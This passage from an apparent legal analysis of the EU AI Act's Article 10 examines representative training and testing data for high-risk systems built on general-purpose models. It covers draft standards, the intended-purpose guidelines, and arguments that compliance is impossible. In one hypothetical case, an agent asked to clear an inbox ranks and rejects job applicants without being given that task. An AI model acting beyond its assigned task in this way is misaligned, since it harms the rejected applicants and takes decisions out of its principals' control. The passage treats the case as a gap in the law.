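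For now, companies have to decide for themselves which reading to follow. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act relies mainly on providers to assess their own systems before launch and requires outside assessment only in limited cases. A company that chooses too lenient a reading may therefore learn of its mistake only when an authority investigates. *Governance-as-Code* puts the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Whichever reading is correct, the company must have representative testing data, so the money it spends collecting that data is unlikely to be wasted.

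### The draft European standards

Harmonised standards could remove some of this uncertainty. They are technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Two of the drafts matter most for Article 10. The first, prEN 18284, covers data sets and is meant to supply metrics for representativeness. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, it will also cover relevance, completeness and correctness, for any kind of data and any AI technology. The second, prEN 18283, covers bias. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists both as still under development. The bias standard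 is further along. DIN's page on that project, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a draft edition dated November 2026, but as of August DIN listed no draft edition of the data set standard.

Neither project description mentions pretrained or general-purpose models. The description of the bias standard covers "any data used to build or assess the AI system", which is wide enough to include pretraining data and so resembles the broad reading. The data set standard is meant for people who create and manage data sets. The software company does this for its test CVs but not for the model's training data.

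*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) gives the most detailed public outline of the two standards. James Davenport leads the working group drafting them. As of June 2025, the data set standard had chapters on planning and governance, raw data, labels, the release and maintenance of data sets, and their use in AI. The bias standard had chapters on recognising bias, measuring it, and reducing it or its effects. None of the listed headings concerned a model that another company had already trained. Many of the listed methods, such as removing bias from raw data or labels, require access to the data, so a customer who uses a model through an API couldn't apply them to the pretraining data. The drafts have presumably changed since then and may now include a section on pretrained models.

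The planned topics in the outline include the "semantic independence" of testing data, which would affect the hiring tool directly. The term presumably means that test cases shouldn't repeat the content of the training data in different words. The software company can't compare the two sets, as a company that trains its own model could, and a sample CV copied from an Italian careers website could easily be in the pretraining data. Real applications that have never been published are much safer for testing.

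Even the finished standards may not specify how representative the data must be. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the accuracy standard sets out metrics and methods but no threshold for how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. If the data set standard does the same, the company will know how to measure the difference between its test applicants and its customers' real ones, but not how large a difference is acceptable. Davenport's slides also contain requests for help with measures of bias and for more input on data set governance, which suggests that the experts found parts of the job hard.

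Until the standards are ready, companies have only weaker documents to follow. *Standardised bias?* describes two from 2024: a European report on data governance and quality for AI, and a technical specification on unwanted bias, adopted from the international standards bodies. Neither is a standard, and the second covers only classification and regression, in which a model assigns a category or a number. The specification therefore suits a tool that scores applicants, but it was not written for general-purpose text models. If the standards process fails, the Commission can issue its own binding "common specifications".

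The process has also been criticized as closed. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most committee members come from industry, and that academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. In late November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, called for more openness about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The lack of openness matters particularly for Article 10, because the choice of metric for representativeness largely determines whose absence from the data counts as a problem.

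### Rules outside the EU

Regulators elsewhere have dealt with the same problem, but the best-known rules don't require a general-purpose model's pretraining data to match every setting where the model is used.

The closest parallel to Article 10 is a set of ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2021 with its Canadian and British counterparts. The third principle is that study participants and data sets should represent the intended patient population. The clinical study, training data and test data should each sufficiently represent relevant patient characteristics, such as age, sex and ethnicity, in a sample of adequate size. This principle combines coverage with sufficiency, and its aim is stated more clearly than the AI Act's. Results should generalise to the intended patients, and developers should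 find out where the model may underperform. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, issued its own version in January 2025, which places the principle under clinical evaluation.

The principles are not legally binding, and they suit devices with a known group of patients. They are much less useful to a company whose medical product runs on a model trained on the open web, because nobody can say which patients a web page represents.

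China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, explicitly cover pretraining. Article 7 requires service providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, and to take effective steps to improve the quality of training data, including their truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The measures are binding, but they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Diversity is also a much easier standard for a general-purpose model to meet than fit with a particular setting, because a developer can make its data more diverse without knowing what its customers will build. The developer could meet a diversity standard and still have almost no text about, for example, care work in Calabria.

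The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary and puts more weight on testing. It advises organisations to demonstrate how a system performs under conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and to document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. It also recommends that they keep monitoring any pretrained models they build on. The software company could follow all of this advice without knowing what was in the pretraining data. But the framework sets no minimum level of performance, and it would not legally oblige the company to fix its tool if testing showed that it worked badly for applicants trained abroad.

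## Intended purpose when a system is sold for every use

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose largely determines whether the system is high-risk. It also determines what the data must represent, because Article 10's data requirements depend on that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Having a person review the output does not by itself exempt a system from the list.

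The hiring tool has a clear purpose. It scores applicants, which is a listed use, and its data must reflect the people who apply to its Italian customers. The purpose of a chat assistant is much harder to identify when its provider sells it for almost any task in any country.

### Purpose, misuse and capability

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its documents and sales material, so the provider's private intentions matter little. If the software company's instructions limit the hiring tool to office jobs but its website shows a care home using it to rank nurses, an authority could reasonably conclude that the tool is also for nurses and ask for test applications from nurses. The provider must also settle the purpose early, because a high-risk system has to comply before it goes on the market.

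Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose the hiring tool's instructions limit it to job applicants, but an employer uses it on current staff's CVs to help decide whom to dismiss. The software company might well have predicted this and has to consider it when managing the tool's risks. But Article 10 refers to the intended purpose, so the company doesn't need data that represent employees facing dismissal.

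An employer that rebuilds a tool for a new use may become responsible for it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department also sets the tool up to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this is likely a "substantial modification", which would make the retailer the provider of what the law treats as a new system. The data would then have to reflect the retailer's own staff as well as its applicants.

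A use isn't part of a system's intended purpose just because the system is capable of it. The European Commission gives the example of a system for comparing bids for a contract. Some bids may come from self-employed people, and choosing among self-employed people is a listed high-risk use, but the system isn't high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of judging them. It becomes high-risk if in practice it selects or excludes the person instead of the proposal.

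### What the draft guidelines do with general assistants

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines removes much of the protection that these distinctions would seem to give the provider of a general assistant. Under these distinctions, ranking job applicants does not become the assistant's intended purpose just because the assistant can do it and the provider can foresee that somebody will ask it to.

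Under that paragraph, the European Commission would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses. This applies particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

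The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that under the draft, foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. But when a provider markets a system for everything, a foreseeable use can become part of the intended purpose unless the provider has clearly ruled it out, which makes it a misuse.

This could greatly expand the data requirements. If a provider sells an assistant throughout the EU without restricting its use, its deemed purpose would include scoring job applicants, and its data would have to be sufficiently representative for that use in every country where it is sold. The same would apply to grading students, judging who can repay a loan and every other use in Annex III, which lists about 25 in eight areas.

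If the provider needed only 300 test cases for each use in each language, as many as the hiring tool, three uses in the EU's 24 official languages would require 72 test sets and 21,600 cases. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford this, although it would need people who know the local jobs, courses and lending rules to set the target scores. Three hundred cases per language is also very few when the applicants range from surgeons to bricklayers.

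Whether the pretraining data count as "training data" under Article 10 determines what the provider would have to show about them. If they do, a provider like OpenAI, which itself trained the models in ChatGPT and can inspect the data, is at least in a better position than the software company behind the hiring tool.

### Does the user set the purpose?

Lawyers at DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), start from nearly the opposite point. They argue that the user of a multi-purpose system decides what to use it for, so the user, not the provider, defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's duties.

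This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended "by the provider". It makes more sense as a description of Article 25(1)(c). Under that provision, a company becomes the provider of a system already on the market if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. The new provider's own instructions and documents then define the purpose, and the original provider may have to cooperate with it.

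But Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so it can't apply to an assistant that is already high-risk under paragraph 12. For example, an employer might use an assistant to rank job applicants. If the assistant's provider sold it without limits, ranking applicants was already among its purposes, so the employer hasn't changed the purpose and is only a deployer. If the provider had properly excluded hiring, the employer has changed the purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

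In the first situation, the assistant's provider needs data that reflect hiring wherever it sells the assistant. In the second, the employer needs data that reflect only its own vacancies and applicants. This is a far smaller task, but the employer probably can't see the model's training data.

DLA Piper accepts that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems. It also points out that many providers advertise their products for HR, recruitment and public-sector decisions, so a short exclusion in their terms of service may not help them.

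BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants the Commission to revise paragraph 12. Its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that this paragraph and two related ones "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. BSA wants contractual limits to count and asks for examples of sufficient limits. It also wants any customer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use to be responsible under Article 25(1)(c), because the original provider may be unable to see or control what customers do.

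Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, calls this a straw man in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Dantas replies that paragraph 12 covers systems based on how providers present them, not on what they can do. A provider can comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that actually excludes those uses. Dantas adds that developers already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can't plausibly claim to be unable to restrict their models.

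Dantas is right about the wording, but the comparison with bombs is weaker. A request for a bomb recipe is usually recognisable, whereas a recruiter can ask for a table of ten people's skills and experience without mentioning a vacancy. But paragraph 12 requires limits that the provider describes consistently, which depends mostly on what the provider writes and how it sells the system. It doesn't clearly require technical blocking.

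BSA's objection has some support in the Act. Article 25(1)(c) would rarely apply to general-purpose systems if nearly all of them were already high-risk, so the legislature presumably expected many to stay outside the category. Paragraph 12 is compatible with that expectation as long as an ordinary provider can realistically meet the standard for limits. If only an assistant that refuses to discuss any CV can meet it, BSA's objection becomes much stronger.

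Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines may still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the extended consultation closed on 23 July. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but it had not done so by early December. Even the final version won't bind the courts. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a customer's use changes a system's purpose.

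### Four harder cases

Schnurr's paper includes several examples that test these rules. The answers become less certain as a person's decision to use AI for a listed purpose becomes less explicit.

#### A purpose-built CV filter

A company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and carefully written instructions, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed the general-purpose system's purpose, even though it hasn't modified that system technically.

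The hiring tool in Italy is almost the same case. The software company behind it rents a model rather than a finished assistant, so one could also say that the company has built a new system. Either way, the company's intended purpose counts, and the data must reflect the jobs and applicants it sells the tool for.

The purpose can still expand later. In a variant of the retailer example, the retailer leaves its tool unchanged but uses it for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level shop jobs. Both uses fall under the same entry in Annex III, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether this expansion is large enough to count as a change of purpose. But a test on applications from shop assistants gives little evidence about applications from accountants, whichever company is responsible for the new test.

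#### An assistant that summarises CVs

Suppose an employer licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Recruiters still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Nobody has built a hiring product, and because nobody had assessed the assistant for a defined purpose beforehand, it is hard to say what the employer's use has changed.

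If the assistant's provider sold it without consistent limits, paragraph 12 points to the provider's purpose. The relevant setting is hiring across the provider's whole market, unless the assistant qualifies for one of the Act's exemptions for minor tasks. If the provider clearly excluded hiring, the focus shifts to the employer and exactly what the recruiters do.

The European Commission treats converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory work, which can be exempt. Suitability scores and competence profiles that affect the shortlist are high-risk. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may also fall outside the rules, but a summary changes that history. If it leaves out a candidate's voluntary work or describes a career break badly, a recruiter who reads only the summary may reject someone they would otherwise have interviewed. Comparing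 candidates is riskier still, because it may count as profiling (automated evaluation of personal characteristics), which is never exempt.

A single recruiter's request probably doesn't change the employer's purpose, but a written instruction telling the HR department to use the assistant to compare all candidates looks much more like a decision to use it for hiring. The employer would then probably be the provider, and the data would have to reflect its own applicants. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports the opposite concern about human review from CDT Europe, a digital rights group, which warns that people may rely too heavily on AI output even when the final decision is formally theirs. CDT Europe,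 too, wants the Commission to specify when a deployer becomes a provider.

#### A teacher who drafts exams

In the university example, teaching staff use a general assistant to write exam questions from their course materials and to produce sample solutions. They then grade the students' answers by hand against these solutions. Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use. Wilson Sonsini notes that the draft guidelines include a system that grades university students, but not one used for informal learning without accreditation, such as a language app.

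Writing questions seems fairly far from grading. Writing the sample solutions is closer, because they can determine which answers earn marks. According to the Commission, a system that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter performs a narrow procedural task and can be exempt, but a system that chooses the qualifications itself can't. By analogy, an assistant that writes a solution following the teacher's marking scheme should be exempt, but one that decides what counts as a good answer might not be.

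If the use is high-risk and the assistant's provider had excluded it, the university's purpose would count, assuming the university, and not just one teacher, had adopted the practice. The data would have to reflect the university's courses, students, language of teaching and marking rules. If the provider had sold the assistant for education without limits, the provider's purpose would count, and it would need data for assessment in every kind of school and university it sells to. Article 10 probably imposes no duty for questions that the teacher checks and rewrites.

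#### An agent that drifts into hiring

In Schnurr's last variant, the provider adds planning and the use of external tools to a general-purpose system, which can then act much more independently inside an organisation. A manager might ask such an agent to clear a shared inbox that includes 200 job applications. If the agent forwards the 20 it ranks highest and rejects the rest, it has selected candidates although nobody assigned it that task.

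The agent can't supply the intended purpose, because Article 3(12) defines it as the use the provider intends. If the provider sold the agent for any kind of office work without limits, paragraph 12 would make hiring part of the provider's purpose, and the data would have to reflect applicants throughout its market. If the provider had consistently excluded hiring and the employer had never asked for it, neither company's purpose would include what the agent did. Nobody would then have been required to use data that represented those 200 applicants, although a wrongly rejected applicant would be harmed just as much.

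Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system when they jointly serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. This would stop a company from splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts, but it wouldn't help when nobody had planned to use AI for hiring.

Schnurr therefore finds Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance on who is responsible. The employer's position would probably change once it noticed what the agent was doing. If it let the agent continue with the next batch of applications, it would have a much harder time denying that it was using the agent for hiring, and the setting the data must represent would be its own vacancies and applicants.

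## The argument that compliance is impossible

If it is this hard to identify what a general assistant is for, it may seem impossible for its data to suit its purpose. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. The data must reflect each setting in which the provider intends people to use the system.
2. Developers intend general-purpose models for settings that nobody can list.
3. No data set can reflect settings that nobody has listed.

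If all three are true, no general-purpose model can comply with Article 10, however much its developer spends on data. This argument is a step-by-step version of an objection that people raised in various forms to an early draft of the AI Act. It was much stronger against that draft than it is against the adopted law.

### The drafts of 2022 to 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their purpose and had no special rules for general-purpose AI. Member states discussed a French draft of such rules on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Their ambassadors agreed on a full text of the Act on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted that text as the Council's position on 6 December.

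Article 4b of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have required any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 10. This would have covered pretrained models even if the customer was going to fine-tune them. Since general-purpose systems have no single intended purpose, Article 4b(6) replaced every reference to the intended purpose with the system's *possible* high-risk uses. The data behind a model would have had to be representative for hiring, lending, grading exams and everything else on the list of high-risk uses, which is very close to what the first two premises describe.

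Two provisions softened this. The Commission would have had 18 months to adopt implementing acts (detailed rules made under a law) to "specify and adapt" the requirements in light of technical feasibility. Article 4c also exempted providers who excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. But providers with sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system could not use this exemption, which probably rules out the provider of any popular chat assistant.

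Nobody could know in 2022 whether the data requirement would be impossible to meet, because that depended on implementing acts the Commission had yet to adopt. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that the consequences for companies were too serious for the legislature to leave the central question to the Commission. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained more broadly that regulating general-purpose AI so widely "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" of the Act.

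Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer made the best-known academic objection in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They argued that the law should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pretrained model. They still wanted rules on transparency and risk management, and they thought non-discrimination rules might apply to model developers as well. They mainly objected to where in the supply chain the Council had put the high-risk duties.

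On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a different plan. Its Article 28b would have required developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, to use only data sets subject to "appropriate data governance measures for foundation models". In particular, developers would have had to examine whether their sources were suitable and whether they might be biased. The article did not require the data to represent any setting, so a developer could have complied without knowing what its customers would build.

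Parliament also proposed two changes to Article 10 itself. The first would have applied the article's criteria only as far as was technically feasible. The second concerned techniques that need no labelled data, and mentioned only data sets "such as for testing and verification". Pretraining a language model needs no labels, so the second change would have come close to writing the testing-only reading of Article 10 into the law. Neither change is in the final Act.

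In November 2023 the Council's presidency tried to combine the two plans. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) would have given model developers separate duties, such as evaluating their models, documenting them and publishing a summary of the training data. It also kept part of the 2022 plan. If deployers could use a general-purpose system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to name those uses and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. A footnote added that a provider who wanted to exclude high-risk uses would have to supply technical means of preventing them, such as refusing to answer certain prompts.

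The final text dropped that duty for general-purpose systems. Parliament's vote of 13 March 2024 also replaced its amendments of June 2023 (Council of the EU, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2024). Under the Act as adopted, model developers must document and summarise their training data, while Article 10 applies to high-risk systems. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) describe the result as a parallel regime for models, added to a framework originally built around systems and their context.

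### A duty on systems, not on models

The argument's first premise is about systems and its second is about models. This mismatch hardly mattered under the 2022 draft, because Article 4b covered both, but it is a serious flaw under the law as adopted.

Suppose two companies build products on the same model. One product is the hiring tool for Italian employers, and the other ranks emergency calls in Finland by urgency, which is also a listed high-risk use. Article 10 applies to each product separately. If it covers the pretraining data, and those data include plenty of Italian but very little Finnish, they might be adequate for the hiring tool but inadequate for the emergency-call product. In that case, the second company can't lawfully sell its product, but this doesn't affect the hiring tool, and nobody has to find a single data set that suits both.

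The argument therefore shows at most that no model can support every possible product. Some products might still be able to use a given model lawfully.

The first premise also exaggerates how closely the data must fit the setting, because Article 10(4) applies only to the extent that the intended purpose requires. The Finnish product needs to handle regional dialects and panicking callers, but not to reflect what Finns write in job applications, even though these come from the same country and are in the same language.

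The law doesn't oblige a developer to succeed in every market. A defender of the argument could reply that a developer wants to sell its model to everyone, so in practice its data will have to represent every setting at once. That correctly describes the developer's business, but if its data are inadequate for Finnish emergency calls, the consequence is that it loses those customers.

### Which settings a provider can list

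Annex III already contains part of the list. An assistant sold for all of the roughly 25 uses in the annex, in all 24 official EU languages, would have to be tested on about 600 combinations of use and language. That is a finite list, although testing all of it would be a very large project, and some uses, such as those in policing and border control, would need cases that few companies could obtain.

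Nobody can list every occupation, region and type of employer within each of the 600 combinations. But the same is true of a program made only for Italian hiring, where a few basic features produced 2,000 kinds of applicant. If Article 10 required a complete list of settings at that level of detail, no hiring system could comply.

Providers can also shorten the list by limiting what they sell. The company behind the hiring tool might restrict it to applications in Italian, for named occupations, at workplaces in Italy. It would have to check that these limits are realistic. For example, an employer with a warehouse in South Tyrol, where most people speak German as their first language, will receive applications in German. The company would then face a fairly ordinary product decision about whether to have the tool send those applications to a recruiter unscored or to collect German test cases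 and support both languages.

The second premise is closest to true for a general assistant whose provider sets no limits on its use. The Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 would count the foreseeable high-risk uses of such an assistant among its intended purposes, which would bring back part of the Council's Article 4b(6). But the provider can avoid this by restricting the general version and selling a separate hiring product with its own test data.

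Agents that take on tasks nobody assigned them are a harder case, because it may be impossible to list their settings in advance. But Article 10 doesn't cover uses that nobody intended, so the problem here is a gap in the law rather than an impossible requirement.

### Data for settings that nobody had in mind

If "reflect" means having the same proportions as the setting, the third premise is partly right, because a single data set can't match several different settings at once, whether or not anyone has listed them. If it means coverage or sufficiency, which seems to fit the wording of Article 10 better, the premise is false. A developer that has never thought about care homes in Calabria may still have collected their job advertisements, the region's rules on care qualifications and years of forum posts by care workers. Data can therefore cover a setting that nobody has listed, although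 checking the coverage requires a list.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's experiment gives this some support, since their coverage sample of Californians also predicted incomes better than the miniature did in most other states. This is weak evidence, because better predictions may still not be good enough, and predicting an income from nine characteristics is far simpler than judging a CV.

A provider can also tell a general-purpose model about its setting, including facts that postdate its training. If Italy introduced a new certificate for care workers next year, the software company could describe it in the tool's instructions the same day. A small scoring model trained only on past applications would have no examples of the certificate, and its provider might need months to collect them. In this respect, a general-purpose model can adapt to its setting more easily than a purpose-built one.

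It is less clear that this helps with Article 10, because that article regulates data sets and an instruction is not a data set. Under the broad reading of "training data", an authority could accept that the tool handles the new certificate perfectly and still object that the pretraining data didn't reflect the certificate. Smith's performance-based definition would avoid this odd result.

The third premise does hold for settings that people have published very little about. Most job applications are private, so a web crawl will contain few of them, and the unwritten habits of local recruiters may not be mentioned on any web page. Collecting more web pages won't solve this, so the provider would have to obtain local records or talk to local people, as it would for any other kind of AI system.

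### Nobody outside the developer can show compliance

Another argument for impossibility needs none of the three premises. Suppose the pretraining data behind the hiring tool are excellent for Italian hiring. The software company still has to prove this before selling the tool, but it can't see the data. The developer can see them but doesn't have to prove anything about Italian hiring. Compliance may then be impossible to show, even though the data are fine.

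Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that companies that build products on a model depend heavily on the quality and completeness of the developer's documentation. The presidency's draft of November 2023 would have entitled these companies to learn the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics. Under the adopted Act, developers record these details for the authorities, but the companies are entitled only to learn the type and origin of the data and how they were curated. A developer could perhaps satisfy this by telling the software company that the data are filtered web pages and licensed books, which would reveal nothing about Italian.

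If pretraining data count as training data and the model is closed, this argument is strong, and it could keep the software company from selling its tool. But several changes would defeat it:

- A court could adopt one of the readings under which the company doesn't have to answer for the quality of the pretraining data.
- The AI company could sell its own hiring tool, since it can inspect its own data.
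- The software company could choose a model whose training data are public, though it might have to accept a less capable one.
- The developer could count the Italian documents about employment in its data and give customers the result without showing them the documents.

The last of these would probably cost far less than training the model. The obstacle is therefore commercial and legal, not technical, and a contract or an amendment to the Act could remove it.

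Even with access to the data, the company would still have to test the tool. Suppose the developer reports that 30 billion of its ten trillion tokens (0.3%) are Italian, and that 20 million of those come from documents about hiring. Nobody has established whether 20 million tokens are enough for scoring applicants. If tests show that the tool works well for all the relevant groups, the count adds fairly little. The count would be more useful if it were close to zero, because the company would then know to test with particular care or to choose another model.

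### When settings disagree about the right answer

Another argument is that even perfect data can't produce one answer that is right everywhere, because people in different settings want different answers.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related point about fairness. Researchers broadly agree that what counts as fair depends on the context, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the context. Raman and colleagues therefore avoid prescribing any particular outcome for such models, such as a rule that a decision-making model must select people from each group at a rate at least 80% of every other group's. Their paper is about fairness in general, not Article 10, but similar reasoning applies to representative data. If two settings require opposite answers to the same question,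 adding data from both doesn't show which answer to give.

For example, suppose an applicant has had five jobs in six years. At technology start-ups in Milan, 90% of recruiters would invite her to an interview, and at family-owned factories in the Veneto, 20% would (invented figures). A tool that doesn't know which kind of employer it is working for has to give the same answer in both cases:

| Tool's answer | Agreement at start-ups | Agreement at factories | Average |
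|---|---|---|---|
| Always invite | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Always reject | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Invite at start-ups, reject at factories | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Telling the tool about the employer raises its average agreement with recruiters from at most 55% to 85%. The remaining 15% comes from recruiters who disagree with their own colleagues. No data can remove that disagreement, and a tool trained from scratch on local applications would face it too, so it isn't a reason to single out general-purpose models.

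The argument is stronger when nobody tells the model about its setting. A recruiter who pastes a CV into a general assistant and asks whether the person seems reliable will get an answer based on the model's learned assumptions, which will probably suit some countries better than others. A system provider can prevent much of this in a hiring product by writing good instructions, but an assistant used without instructions will still rely on those assumptions.

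Some disagreements are also about what employers *should* do. If many employers in an area avoid hiring women with young children, representative data will contain that preference, and the provider has to decide not to reproduce it. This problem limits what a rule about representative data can achieve for any AI system, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose model can't comply. Article 10 requires data suited to a purpose, not universal agreement with the tool's scores.

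### Keep the models out, or change the rule

People who accept some version of the impossibility argument can conclude either that general-purpose models should not be put to high-risk uses or that the rule should change.

#### Keeping the models out

The Council came closest to the first conclusion in 2022, but its Article 4c let providers avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses and did not require them to do so. Dantas, the adviser who defended the Commission's draft guidelines, likewise describes a version that excludes high-risk uses as one of a provider's lawful options.

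Regulators could reasonably go further and exclude these models until somebody shows that the data are suitable. Applicants suffer from the tool's mistakes but have no say in which model it runs on. The law also doesn't usually exempt sellers from a requirement because it is hard to prove they meet it. A company couldn't sell hospitals an X-ray program with unchecked training images by arguing that there were too many to check. Employers also have alternatives, such as a small scoring model trained on 50,000 Italian applications that the provider and an auditor can inspect.

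But an alternative with better-documented data may still treat applicants worse. If the 50,000 records contain employers' past decisions, the small model may learn their prejudices, and it may interpret an unusual CV far less accurately than a large language model does. Excluding the use might also fail to stop it. Recruiters who have a general assistant on their computers can paste CVs into it even if its terms forbid this, and then nobody will have tested it on Italian applications or given it instructions on how Italian degree marks work. Article 4c partly addressed this problem by requiring providers to act against misuse they learned of.

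*The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) raises the economic objection that classifying language models as high-risk because they are general may impede AI development in the EU. It also opposes leaving them almost unregulated, arguing that telling people they are dealing with an AI is not enough because it doesn't help them distinguish true answers from invented ones.

#### Changing the rule

Among supporters of the second conclusion, Hacker, Engel and Mauer instead wanted the rules to depend on the specific application. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) similarly recommends focusing on specific tasks for most purposes until there is more evidence, because harm often arises when people use AI rather than during training.

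The 2024 Act gave those who argue that compliance is impossible much of what they wanted, since Article 10 applies to systems with a high-risk purpose. The main remaining question is whether a system's "training data" include the pretraining data of its model. Legislators could answer it by returning to Parliament's 2023 wording and applying the criteria only to testing data when training needs no labels. They had an opportunity to do so when the Act was amended in 2026. The amending regulation was meant to solve problems with implementing the Act without reducing protection, according to the Council of the EU (2026), but it left the central paragraphs of Article 10 unchanged.

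Raman and colleagues would rely more on disclosure, research and testing. They doubt that curating a data set can ensure fairness, because researchers know too little about how a developer's choices affect people further down the supply chain. They want companies that offer models to disclose whom they supply and to study how development choices affect fairness, or at least to release enough information for outside researchers to study this. Companies that build on the models would disclose information about their users and test their products thoroughly. For the hiring tool, this would shift most of the effort from examining the pretraining data to finding out how the tool treats Italian applicants.

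As Raman and colleagues acknowledge, gathering information doesn't guarantee accountability. The software company could publish a report showing that its tool is bad at scoring nurses trained in Romania, and keep selling the tool. Another rule would have to prevent that, such as the Act's accuracy requirement in Article 15.

Tests can also miss rare faults. If the tool badly misreads one application in 500, a random test of 300 applications has about a 55% chance of including none that it would misread. In theory, someone who knew the training data might predict the fault, but it seems unlikely that anyone would find it by looking through ten trillion tokens. A larger test, followed by checks on real applications after launch, would probably be a better use of the money.

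Meyers and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, in which regulators first watch how well contracts, market incentives and existing duties deal with the risks of general-purpose systems, and then write guidance based on what works. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to general-purpose models, supported their project for CERRE, although the views are the authors' own.

For hiring, the case for changing or clarifying the rule on pretraining data seems stronger than the case for exclusion, as long as representative testing remains compulsory. Applications arrive every day, so a provider can collect enough of them to test how its tool treats most groups. Exclusion makes more sense where nobody can assemble a good test set. For example, a system that helps to control an electricity grid, another listed high-risk use, may matter most in emergencies that happen once in twenty years.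 Its provider would have few real cases to test it on, and could not inspect a closed model's training data instead.

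## Evidence of performance gaps between cultures and languages

How much testing a provider needs to do depends partly on how large the failures usually are. The model behind the hiring tool could misread an application written in Italian, or misjudge the value of an Italian qualification. It could interpret the application correctly but assess it by another country's idea of a good employee. It could also score two equally qualified people differently because of their names or dialects. Researchers study these problems with different methods and have found quite different results. The leading models of 2026 have nearly closed the gap in reading most widely spoken languages. The evidence on local knowledge is more mixed, and much of the evidence on unequal treatment comes from models that companies have since replaced.

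### Scores by language

Most multilingual scores come from translated exams. MMLU, a test written in English, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each Claude model's score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. An earlier version of the page covered models from 2024:

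| Language | Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
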